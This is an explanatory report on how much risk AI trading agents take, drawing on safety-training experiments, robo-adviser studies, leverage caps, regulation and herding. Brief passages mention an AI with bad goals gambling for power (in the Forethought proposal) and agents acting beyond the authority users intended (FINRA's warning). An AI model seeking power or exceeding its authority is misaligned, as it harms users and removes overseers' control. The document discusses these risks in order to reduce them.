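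Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) extended the work in *AI as Decision-Maker*, where they covered 50 models and gave five of them the extra training. They also changed the bet to one with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, which gains about 15 cents per dollar staked on average. Full training cut the Mistral model's average stake from $5.65 to $1.05, which reduced its average gain by about 70 cents.

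Whether that is too cautious depends on what the $10 represents. For someone with thousands of dollars in savings, staking the whole $10 is reasonable. If the $10 were all the agent had and it faced the bet repeatedly, the Kelly fraction would be about 6%, or $0.62. By that standard, the training moved the agent from reckless betting to sensible betting. An agent that always staked 56.5% of its money would typically lose about 23% of it per round, while one that always staked 10.5% would see its money grow very slightly.

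Across the five models, a 10% improvement on the ethics questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk appetite. But GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of those questions correctly, barely changed, so the estimate relies heavily on a few weaker models, especially Mistral's. The evidence from the wider comparison is also modest. Among models with a published safety ranking, the safer ones tended to take less risk, but the ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in two of the tests.

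Full training may also have damaged the Mistral model. Its accuracy at recognizing the sentiment of a text fell from 70% to 17%, while the other four models changed little. When Ouyang and colleagues told the fully trained copy to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it staked nothing each time, although it had staked some money with no instruction. When told to be risk-loving, the copy trained only to be harmless staked $9.00, more than the original model's $8.16. It staked $0.10 when told to be risk-averse.

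A forecasting test gave a similar result. Ouyang and colleagues had the models read transcripts of large companies' calls with investors from 2015 to 2019 and predict whether each company would change its capital spending. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model's average score was 0.124, while the fully trained copy's was 0.001, with zeros for at least half of the calls. A forecaster that nearly always expects no change is more uninformative than cautious. After training on honesty alone, the model's scores were more strongly related to later spending than the original model's, so some safety training made the model more useful.

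### Whether instructions can undo the caution

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models before and after their developers gave them instruction training. They used a 13-question risk tolerance test that financial planners give to investors, and averaged each score over 20 runs. Higher scores mean more appetite for risk.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
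|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Developers' training made both models slightly more cautious by default, which agrees with Ouyang and colleagues, but also much easier to turn into risk-takers. One likely reason is that developers train models to follow many kinds of instructions, while Ouyang and colleagues' 178 examples taught a narrower lesson. Also, a model's questionnaire answers about what it would do in general may not predict its trades.

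Wang and colleagues found that prompts shifted a model's risk appetite in the intended direction but not by a precise amount, and that further training gave more stable control. So a deployer that wants a bolder agent can probably get one, but a user who only types instructions may get more or less risk than intended. All of these models are small and old by late 2026, and current models differ in how much risk they take.

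### Caution about the agent's own money

A developer might avoid cautious agents if it expected them to be less useful than a rival's. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research nonprofit, argues that cautious agents can be about as useful as risk-neutral ones. It proposes making AIs averse to risk with their own resources, such as money or computing time they may spend as they like. The main purpose is safety, because an AI with bad goals would then prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble for power. Such an AI's commercial appeal would depend on whether it was also timid with its user's money.

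Forethought answers that the user can prevent this by choosing how to pay the AI. Its example AI has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose the AI must choose for its user between a sure $400 and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. If the AI kept all the money, it would value the coin flip at $69 and take the $400. If it receives 1% of the proceeds, it is choosing between a sure $4 and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. It values that flip at $4.88, so it flips the coin, as a risk-neutral user would want.

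Paying the AI by lottery would keep its risk aversion from affecting its choice. Suppose the user pays the AI $10 with a probability equal to the user's proceeds divided by $1,000. Taking the $400 gives the AI a 40% chance of the $10, and flipping the coin gives it a 50% chance. Any AI that prefers $10 to nothing will flip the coin, however much it dislikes risk.

Forethought compares this with hedge funds. Most hedge fund traders are risk averse about their own wealth, but their employers design salaries and bonuses that lead them to trade closer to risk-neutrally. Such incentives can also encourage too much risk. Performance fees that rewarded gains without penalizing losses helped make selling crash insurance attractive to Oz, the fund manager in Foster and Young's example. A badly designed payment scheme could likewise make a cautious AI reckless with its user's money.

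Another worry is that a risk-averse AI would stop working hard once it had earned some money, because each extra dollar would add less utility. Forethought replies that the utility function describes preferences between gambles, not effort. Rich people may work less for a dollar because they dislike effort, and developers could try to train AIs not to share that dislike.

The AI also doesn't have to be very risk averse about everyday sums. If the utility function uses 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a coin flip for $2,001. It would be almost risk-neutral about ordinary purchases without any special payment scheme, but would still avoid gambles over many millions.

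The argument depends on the AI wanting to be paid. Today's trading agents earn no wages and get their caution from training and instructions. Forethought acknowledges that training an AI to avoid risk could also make it timid or unambitious in general, and recommends experiments to find out. Ouyang and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since training on helpfulness and honesty alone changed how a model invested.

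### What sellers offered before regulators stepped in

Caps on leverage test whether sellers choose caution without being required to. If they do, a cap should change little, because few sellers would have offered more leverage than it allows.

In October 2010, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50 for major currencies and 20 for others. It had first proposed a cap of 10, but raised it after brokers and traders objected. In *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, Heimer and Simsek (2019) compared US traders with European traders, whom the cap did not cover, before and after the cap took effect. Subtracting the European change from the US change removes the effect of anything that hit both groups, such as a turbulent month in currency markets.

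The leverage cap reduced trading volume by 23% and the losses of high-leverage traders by 40%. Brokers' operating capital fell by 25%, but the gap between their buying and selling prices did not change relative to the rest of the market. So supplying leverage had been good for brokers' business even though it harmed many of their customers, and fear of blame had not stopped them from doing it.

European regulators found a similar market. In August 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) capped leverage on contracts for difference, which are bets on price changes, at levels from 30 for major currencies to 2 for cryptocurrencies. At a leverage of 30, a 3.3% fall wipes out the customer's stake. National regulators had found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on these products. ESMA also made sellers publish the percentage of their own customers who lost money, which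 makes blame easier to assign.

These cases count against the view that sellers are naturally cautious. But currency brokers' customers chose their own leverage, so a broker could say that a loss was the customer's decision. A developer whose agent chose the size of the position has a weaker defense. The caps are therefore better evidence about agents that follow a user's risk setting than about agents that choose how much risk to take.

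A cap can also help sellers who prefer caution. In the example where each bad year costs $100, a developer might choose an exposure of 1.25 only because a rival would otherwise take its customers. If a regulator limits every agent to 0.5, the developer can offer a cautious agent without losing customers to a riskier one.

### Regulators and trading agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to trading agents. In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule could have restrained a broker that profits from trading volume and offers an agent that trades often, though it would not have capped the agent's risk.

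FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that badly designed reward functions could lead them to decisions that harm investors. Its existing supervision rules apply to brokers that use such agents, but the rules give less protection when a broker treats the agent as the customer's own tool, as Robinhood does with outside agents.

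The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, had similarly said in 2024 that investment firms remain responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. In January 2026, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance.

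Such duties give sellers a reason to be cautious if regulators enforce them after losses. They do little to punish a firm whose agent leaves customers' money in cash for years, although a duty to deliver good outcomes could in principle cover that too.

Interactive Brokers and Robinhood have both loosened their own limits on agents since launch, though neither lets agents borrow. This pattern fits sellers who start cautiously because they fear an early scandal, then relax their limits as they gain experience or as rivals offer more. There was no severe crash in these six months, so we can't tell which limits would survive one.

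### Professional traders

Firms that trade for themselves or for large clients bear more of the losses, so if this view is right, they should be slower to hand over control to AI agents. The traders in St. Clair's November 2026 article fit this prediction, but they have an interest in believing that rogue agents are too dangerous to replace them. The other reason they give for why agents won't replace them, human relationships, is unrelated to risk.

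Banks may be cautious more because they lack controls than because they distrust the models. *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* (Lipsky, 2026) reported from an industry conference in September that models were capable enough, but that banks lacked the platforms and governance to run agents safely. If so, their caution could end quickly once they build them.

Agents can affect how much risk a firm takes even if they don't place orders. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes the case for using them to analyze investments, risks and portfolio choices for human managers. A manager who relies on an overly cautious agent's analysis may invest too little, and people will probably blame the manager rather than the developer.

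### Changing the default or the supplier

A cautious default matters less if users can change it. If 80% of customers keep a default exposure of 0.5 and 20% raise it to 4, the average exposure is 1.2, more than twice the default. The developer may not mind, because a customer who chose the higher setting will find it harder to blame the developer for a loss. A cautious but adjustable default may therefore protect the seller more than the customer.

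Developers are making such settings easier to build. Some earlier methods train a model to avoid its worst outcomes at one fixed level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the desired level as an input, including levels not used in training. With this method, a deployer could serve bold and cautious customers with the same model, and a developer's preference for caution would determine only the default setting.

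Many people never change the default, however. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that when a US company automatically enrolled new employees in its pension plan, a substantial fraction kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a low-risk money market fund. A cautious default could similarly keep the average customer's risk down, but do little to restrain those who most want to gamble.

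Those customers can also switch suppliers. After the European caps took effect, some firms encouraged customers to register as professionals or to open accounts with affiliates outside the EU, where the caps did not apply. A user who finds one trading agent too cautious can connect another to the same brokerage account in minutes, unless the broker restricts which agents it accepts.

The suppliers with the least to lose may be the most willing to take these customers. A new company with few assets and no reputation might pay almost nothing after a bad year, so it would earn close to the full $50 per customer at any exposure. Large developers could then all choose caution while small ones compete to offer the riskiest agent. Brokers' limits would apply to both groups, because every agent needs a brokerage account to trade.

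## The case that competition matches agents to users, and the robo-adviser evidence

If a seller can set how much risk an agent takes for each customer, it can serve both bold and cautious customers. If every seller can do this, the risk agents take should come to vary as much as their users' preferences do. The average agent would then take more risk only if users wanted more risk.

### Why sellers would offer a range

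Suppose two groups of customers invest in the earlier asset, with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Bold customers hold 40% of the money and want an exposure of 1.25. Cautious customers hold the other 60%, are 2.5 times as risk averse, and want an exposure of 0.5. To a customer with risk aversion γ, an exposure of f is worth as much as a sure return above cash of

fμ − ½γf²σ²

where γ is 1 for the bold customers and 2.5 for the cautious ones.

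| Exposure | Value to a bold customer, per year | Value to a cautious customer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.25% |
| 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 1.25 | 3.1% | −1.6% |

A seller with one agent for everyone might compromise on an exposure of 0.8. A rival that offered one agent at 0.5 for cautious customers and another at 1.25 for bold ones could charge up to 0.4 percentage points a year more and still attract both groups. Once everyone had switched, the average exposure would still be 0.8, but the agents would differ more. Trading gains would then raise the bold customers' share of the money from 40% to about 41% in an average year, unless those customers spent their gains.

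People differ in their attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments from 2002 in which Holt and Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier gambles. Across the conditions tested, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, 13% to 29% were neutral, and 6% to 15% preferred risk.

The argument assumes that sellers can find out what each customer wants, that customers would notice a poor match, and that sellers earn the same from every level of risk. Robo-advisers have sold portfolios with adjustable risk for more than a decade, so their record can test these assumptions.

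### Proxies and tools

An agent can suit its user in two ways. It can be what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a proxy, which copies the user's attitude to risk, or it can be an off-the-shelf tool that the user picks for its attitude to risk. Users can predict how a proxy will behave if they know themselves well, but they need a tool's track record to predict how it will behave.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe arrangements between these two. An agent might copy its user's attitude to risk except where the user is reckless, or start from a default and adjust partway towards the user's attitude. A developer could offer a choice of agents, or one agent that takes less risk when the stakes are higher. If a developer offers only one agent with a fixed attitude to risk, users who want a different attitude must switch developers.

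Copying a person's attitudes to risk is difficult because those attitudes can conflict. A saver may prefer a safe deposit to shares every year but also fear being poor in retirement, which is more likely if they always choose the deposit. An agent acting for the saver would have to follow one attitude and ignore the other.

Copying the user's attitude to risk may also be the wrong goal. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and happens to win. If the client cares only about money, the gamble did no harm, and a tool with a better strategy would serve the client better than a proxy that copies the client's caution. But if the client minds the gamble itself, the adviser has failed even though the account grew.

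### How a robo-adviser sets one client's risk

Robo-advisers are closer to tools. Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, trace them to two US firms, Betterment and Wealthfront, which began advising ordinary investors in 2010. A client answers an online questionnaire, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign a risk category. Each category has a ready-made portfolio, usually of cheap index funds. Firms usually design these portfolios with mean-variance optimization, which finds the mix of assets with the highest expected return at each level of volatility.

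Suppose Ana has $10,000 to invest, and an imaginary firm asks her five questions about her goal, time horizon, income, experience and how she would react to a loss. Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points. The firm gives clients who score up to 6 a conservative portfolio, those who score 7 to 13 a moderate one, and the rest an aggressive one. Ana scores 11, so she gets the moderate portfolio. The portfolios below come from a Charles Schwab guide that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

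| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Return per year | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Volatility | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Maximum loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

Ana gets the moderate portfolio, so the firm buys $6,000 of shares and $3,000 of bonds and leaves $1,000 in cash. If shares then fall by 20%, her account is worth $8,800 and shares make up only 55% of it. The firm then rebalances the account, which means restoring the original proportions, by selling $360 of bonds and using that money and $120 of her cash to buy $480 of shares. If shares had doubled instead, they would have grown to 75% of her account, and the firm would have sold some so that the rising market didn't make her account riskier.

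Ana would have had 80% in shares if she had scored three more points. Small details of a questionnaire can affect such scores. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* reports a survey of experienced US investors in which the order of the choices significantly influenced their answers to common risk questions.

### The same client at different firms

Ana's portfolio would also depend on which firm she chose. In 2015, the research firm Cerulli Associates compared what seven robo-advisers recommended for a 27-year-old saving for retirement. According to Boreiko and Massarotti, the recommended portfolios ranged from 51% to 90% equities (company shares).

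In 2019, Boreiko and Massarotti ran a larger test on 28 German and 25 US robo-advisers. They invented three 48-year-old men with the same income and line of work but low, medium or high risk tolerance, and answered every firm's questionnaire as each man.

| Client | Average recommended in equities | Standard deviation across firms | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 28 points | 0% | 100% |
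| Moderate | 56% | 23 points | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 23 points | 18% | 100% |

The average recommended equity share rises from conservative to aggressive clients, so the questionnaires distinguish between them. But the ranges overlap almost completely. If the recommendations followed bell curves, a conservative client at one randomly chosen firm would get a higher equity share than an aggressive client at another about 15% of the time.

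The clients' risk profiles explained 28% of the variation in the share of equities recommended. Adding facts about the firms, mainly their country and the mix of funds they offered, raised this to 58%. For the conservative client, a firm whose menu had 10 percentage points more equity funds recommended about 8 points more in equities. Boreiko and Massarotti suggest that firms favor the assets they know best, but it could also be that firms that want their clients to hold equities stock more equity funds.

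The test itself may have caused some of the disagreement. All three men said they were saving for retirement but would invest for only three to five years. A firm that gave more weight to the short horizon would recommend few equities even to the aggressive client, while one that gave more weight to the retirement goal might recommend many.

*To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarizes a study in which Tertilt and Scholz tested combinations of answers to the questionnaires of seven German, three US and three UK robo-advisers in 2016. Some firms asked questions that had no effect on their risk assessment. Most questionnaires also fell short of the usual standard for reliability, which requires consistent answers to questions about the same attitude. Ross concluded that the algorithms tended to err on the side of caution.

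Within a single firm, recommendations follow clients' answers much more closely. Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, used software to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisers and collected about 243,000 recommendations. At the average firm, the answers explained about 82% of the variation in risky assets, which they defined as everything except bonds. Questions about attitude to risk mattered most at 12 of the 16.

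Each firm's set of portfolios still limits how closely it can match a client. Twelve of the 16 firms offered ten or fewer portfolios, and the range of risk differed widely between firms, as these five show.

| Robo-adviser | Lowest share of risky assets | Highest share of risky assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cominvest | 0% | 100% |
| Scalable Capital | 9% | 79% |
| Robin | 17% | 69% |
| Navigator | 22% | 63% |
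| Growney | 30% | 100% |

Whatever answers a client gives, Navigator won't recommend putting 80% in risky assets, and Growney won't recommend 20%. Competition could still serve clients suited to either allocation if they compared firms. But a client who is advised to hold 40% by one firm and 60% by another can't easily tell which is the better match.

Competition may also reward firms for confirming what clients already believe. Scherer and Lehner give the example of a young government employee whose future salary makes up 90% of her wealth. The salary is about as safe as a government bond, so she could put all her savings in equities and still have only 10% of her wealth at risk. But if she had told a website that she disliked risk, she might not trust advice to do this, and the firm might struggle to defend the advice in court after a crash. Scherer and Lehner think firms ignore circumstances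 like hers for commercial reasons, not because they don't know the theory.

Firms also differ in which client traits they match. Unlike most of the German firms, one of the largest US robo-advisers bases its recommendations mainly on the client's goal and time horizon, according to Scherer and Lehner's *What drives robo advice*.

### Whether human advisers match clients better

In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets and the most tolerant held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income and the other client traits in the data explained only 12% of the variation in risky share. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed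 a client's risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most tolerant clients.

Clients might have caused this pattern by choosing advisers who shared their attitudes, which would be a form of matching. Foerster and colleagues tested this with clients who had to switch because their adviser died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved toward those of the new adviser's other clients. So advisers influenced how much risk their clients took, even if clients also tended to choose advisers who shared their attitudes.

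Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Advisors and Retirees’ Risk-Taking*, found a similar pattern among more than 37,000 Canadian retirees. Client traits explained 7% of the variation in the share of money held in risky assets, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 36%. The retirees kept 60% to 70% of their money in risky assets, about twice the share under common rules of thumb. Retired advisers held a similar share, so they probably believed in their advice and were not simply seeking commissions.

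The extra risk may have helped these clients. In Cole and colleagues' model, households without an adviser hold so little in equities that it hurts them as much as an extra fee of 0.6% a year would. An adviser who changes a client's attitude to risk can therefore do more good than one who follows it.

The 12% for human advisers and the 28% for robo-advisers are not comparable, because Boreiko and Massarotti chose three very different clients while Foerster and colleagues studied real ones. The differences between advisers are easier to compare. If robo-advisers' recommendations to the moderate client followed a bell curve, moving from the 25th-percentile adviser to the 75th would change the equity share by about 31 points, compared with 20 for human advisers. Part of that gap may reflect the fact that the robo-advisers came from two countries. Still, automation has not removed the adviser's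 influence on the recommended equity share.

### How clients' portfolios changed

Robo-advice can also change how much risk people take when they start using it. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a robo-adviser that built portfolios from investors' existing holdings and preferences. Poorly diversified investors increased their stock holdings, but their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those already well diversified ended up with fewer stocks. An earlier version (2018) found the gains among people who had held fewer than five stocks. The tool barely affected diversification for those who had held more than ten.

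An investor can put more money into stocks and still take less risk by holding more of them, because the stocks' separate ups and downs partly cancel out. Suppose each stock has a volatility of 40% and any two have a correlation of 0.3. An investor with half their money in one stock and half in cash has a volatility of 20%. If they instead put 80% of the money into 20 stocks in equal amounts, the volatility falls to about 18.5%. Most robo-adviser studies measure risk by equity share, which rises from 50% to 80% in this example, so they would wrongly count this investor as taking more risk.

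In D'Acunto and colleagues' study, investors who adopted the service traded more and had larger accounts than those who didn't, so the results may not apply to everyone. But Brière and Bianchi also found that risk-adjusted returns rose, as did equity exposure, in a study of employee savings plans whose members could follow or ignore a robo-adviser's proposals. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising*, a study of a service from the fund company Vanguard, found that the clients who gained most included those with little investment experience and those who had held a lot of cash.

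Human advisers can have a similar effect by persuading people to invest at all. Canada tightened its rules for advisers in 2001 but exempted Quebec. Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking*, compared Quebec with the other provinces, where fewer households used advisers after the change. They estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's money in risky assets by 30 percentage points, mainly because more households invested in the stock market. They found no clear difference in risk among households that already owned risky assets.

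The spread of AI agents could have the same effect. If agents persuade people who hold only cash to buy shares, households will take more risk on average even if no agent starts taking more risk than before.

### When the seller earns more from cash

A seller that earns more from one asset has a reason to recommend it to everyone. Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash in clients' portfolios to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

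Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. But its own analysis showed that the cash would reduce their returns under most market conditions. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Schwab had a reason to prefer safer portfolios because its bank profited from clients' cash, which has no market risk. But the SEC said that clients would earn less "even while taking on the same amount of risk". This could happen if the cash replaced bonds instead of shares. Suppose an account holds 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash instead of 60% shares and 40% bonds. If bonds pay 3% and cash pays 0.5%, the client loses 0.5% a year, or $50 on $10,000, and the account is almost as volatile as before. The average US robo-adviser in Boreiko and Massarotti's sample would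 have charged $35 a year on the same account.

A client who compared only fees and equity shares would have thought Schwab's product was a bargain. Competition can therefore give clients the level of risk they want without protecting them from a seller's hidden costs.

### Whether robo-advisers became bolder as they grew

No study has measured whether robo-advisers' risk levels rose as the industry grew. Boreiko and Massarotti recommended tracking each firm's advice over time, but their data come only from 2019. Comparing their averages with Cerulli's 2015 range would not show a trend, because Cerulli's client was 27 years old and theirs were 48.

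A good test would send the same invented clients to the same firms every year. It would weight each firm's advice by the money it manages, because the average risk clients are advised to take can rise when bolder firms grow faster than cautious ones, even if no firm changes its advice. It would also include firms that closed, since researchers could otherwise mistake the failure of bold firms for a general move toward caution.

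The existing studies show that robo-advisers with very different levels of risk can operate at the same time, but not that competition leaves the average level of risk unchanged, which is the main prediction of the matching view.

Some closures had little to do with risk. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO closed its German robo-adviser, Prospery, because it was less profitable than the bank's traditional private banking. Boreiko and Massarotti also cite a 2018 Morningstar estimate that a robo-adviser spends about £300 to gain a client who brings in £70 a year. The client must then stay for more than four years to cover that cost. A firm may therefore fail even if it matches its clients well, and its closure changes the average level of risk only by coincidence.

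### From questionnaires to language models

Language-model agents could match users more closely than questionnaires do. A user can describe their job, debts and worries in their own words, and the agent can ask about anything unclear. It could take the government employee's safe salary into account, which the German robo-advisers mostly did not.

But a robo-adviser's fixed rules make its advice easier to check than a language model's. Scherer and Lehner tried 7,290 combinations of answers at Scalable Capital and found that one question about attitude to risk explained 89% of the variation in recommendations. Scalable's customers can now also trade through language models, and nobody can test every sentence they might write to one. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that prompts change a model's risk appetite, but not precisely, so two customers who want the same risk could get different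 portfolios because they worded their requests differently.

A model may also influence how much risk its users take, as human advisers do. If it fills gaps in instructions with its own assumptions, its users will take similar risks even when they would have chosen different ones. Human advisers in Foerster and colleagues' data had about 80 clients on average, while one model could affect millions of accounts.

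Outside finance, users set an agent's risk less directly. A company can require approval for every command a coding agent runs, or let it work alone on a copy of the database. These permissions limit the damage the agent can do, but they don't specify how it should weigh speed against safety when it has a choice. The robo-adviser studies cannot show how well such settings match what companies want.

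A perfect match may also be undesirable if other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Developers and regulators would have to restrict such an agent, even if customers would pay for it.

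## The case that similarity matters more than boldness: herding among trading agents

Even if every agent matched its user's attitude to risk, the market could become riskier, because its risk also depends on how often agents buy or sell the same things at the same time. When agents trade for separate reasons, most of their orders cancel out, so cautious agents that trade alike can move prices more than bold agents that trade independently.

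### The correlation floor

Suppose N agents trade the same share. An agent's daily order is positive when it buys and negative when it sells. The orders average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which is larger for bolder agents, and any two agents' orders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

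Var(average order) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part divided by N but does not change ρσ², so the variance of their average order never falls below ρσ².

| Number of agents | Cautious but similar (σ = 1, ρ = 0.3) | Bold but independent (σ = 3, ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The table gives the standard deviation of the average order. With 100 agents, it is nearly twice as high for the cautious group as for a group three times as bold. The bold group's standard deviation is higher only with fewer than 28 agents.

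The average order of N agents whose orders have pairwise correlation ρ varies as much as that of N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent agents, so the 100 cautious agents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Real models can be more correlated than these agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68.

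The formula also implies that boldness matters more when agents' orders are already fairly correlated. Doubling every agent's σ always doubles the standard deviation of the average order, while in a large group, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 1 increases that standard deviation by only 83%. Similarity therefore makes the most difference when agents start out nearly independent.

### Why agents trade alike

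Agents may imitate each other. If an agent sees heavy buying, it may conclude that the buyers know something and buy too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes this as a tendency to follow the crowd when an agent has little evidence of its own. The paper argues that a wider variety of models would not prevent this. It proposes either interaction rules that don't make agents more deferential under stress, or separate groups of agents that face separate environments.

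Two agents that never observe each other can still make the same trade because they run on the same model and reason in the same way. A wider variety of models would help, but not if they all read the same false news story. In that case, the agents need a wider variety of sources.

Agents may also have to sell at the same time, whatever they believe. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, gives the example of stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price falls to a set level. If many agents choose similar levels, a single price drop triggers all their orders, and those sales push the price down further.

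Leverage has the same effect. Suppose agents that keep their leverage at 4 hold 10% of all shares. If prices fall by 1%, each agent must sell about 3% of its shares to bring its leverage back to 4, so together they sell 0.3% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, these sales lower prices by another 0.3%, which forces more sales. The total fall is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43%. Agents at a leverage of 1 would not need to sell, so in this case boldness makes the agents act alike.

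### How selection makes agents more alike

Suppose ten models each run a tenth of a very large number of trading accounts. Two accounts' orders have a correlation of 0.8 if they use the same model and 0.3 if they use different ones, so the average correlation is 0.35. If each account's order has a standard deviation of 1, the average order has a standard deviation of 0.59. If all customers then switch to the model that won last year, the average correlation rises to 0.8 and the standard deviation of the average order rises to 0.89.

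The winner would have to be about a third more cautious than the average model to cancel the effect of everyone using it. But rankings by recent returns tend to favor bold models. If the winner were 50% bolder than average, the standard deviation would be 1.34, more than twice its starting value. The switch could also move prices, because customers would sell their old agents' holdings and buy the new agent's choices at about the same time.

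This can happen even if customers don't chase returns. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) points out that each deployer has a reason to use the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with a wider variety of models.

The use of language models is already concentrated. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures for September 2026 in which one provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. In the market for models that companies build into their own products, three providers received 88% of spending in 2025. Kohli combined these shares with an estimate of how much different models agree, and calculated that the views of any number of agents would vary as much as those of about 2.0 independent investors at the chatbot market's concentration, or 2.7 at the business market's. Splitting the market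 among very many providers would raise the figure only to about 3.5, because models from different providers also agree with one another.

These figures depend on assuming that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from their clients' personal circumstances. Chatbot use is also a poor guide to which models run trading accounts, and nobody publishes each model's share of those accounts.

### Earlier strategies that traded alike

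Investors had trouble with similar strategies long before language models. Portfolio insurance, popular in the 1980s, was cautious from each client's point of view because it limited losses by selling shares as prices fell. Kohli cites estimates that institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion this way in October 1987, when the US stock market crashed, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

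In August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares with computer models suffered large losses within days, although the market as a whole moved much less. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling those that had done well. The strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and recovered most of that on the fourth. They suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then cut their own positions and made the losses worse. At a leverage of 4, a 7% loss costs a fund 28% of its capital, so many funds could not wait for prices to recover.

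Ross and colleagues give the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as another example, attributing it to algorithms with similar rules of thumb. US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value. Kirilenko and colleagues, however, examined trading records from the futures market and concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but did make it worse. These firms at first bought from a large automated seller, but they kept their holdings small and soon sold again. A strict limit on holdings is cautious for one firm, but when many firms have such limits, few are willing to keep buying in a crash.

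But similar algorithms do not always destabilize a market. Chaboud and colleagues found in 2014 that algorithmic traders in the currency market used highly correlated strategies, but found no clear evidence that these strategies added to volatility. Prices became more efficient, leaving traders fewer gaps between related exchange rates to exploit. These average effects do not rule out rare crises like the one in 2010.

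### Whether more capable models trade more alike

Algorithms may trade alike because they all correct the same mispricing, which makes prices more accurate. To separate this from other reasons for trading alike, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario and used a regression to remove the part of each model's orders that the gap explained. They then measured how closely what was left of the orders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

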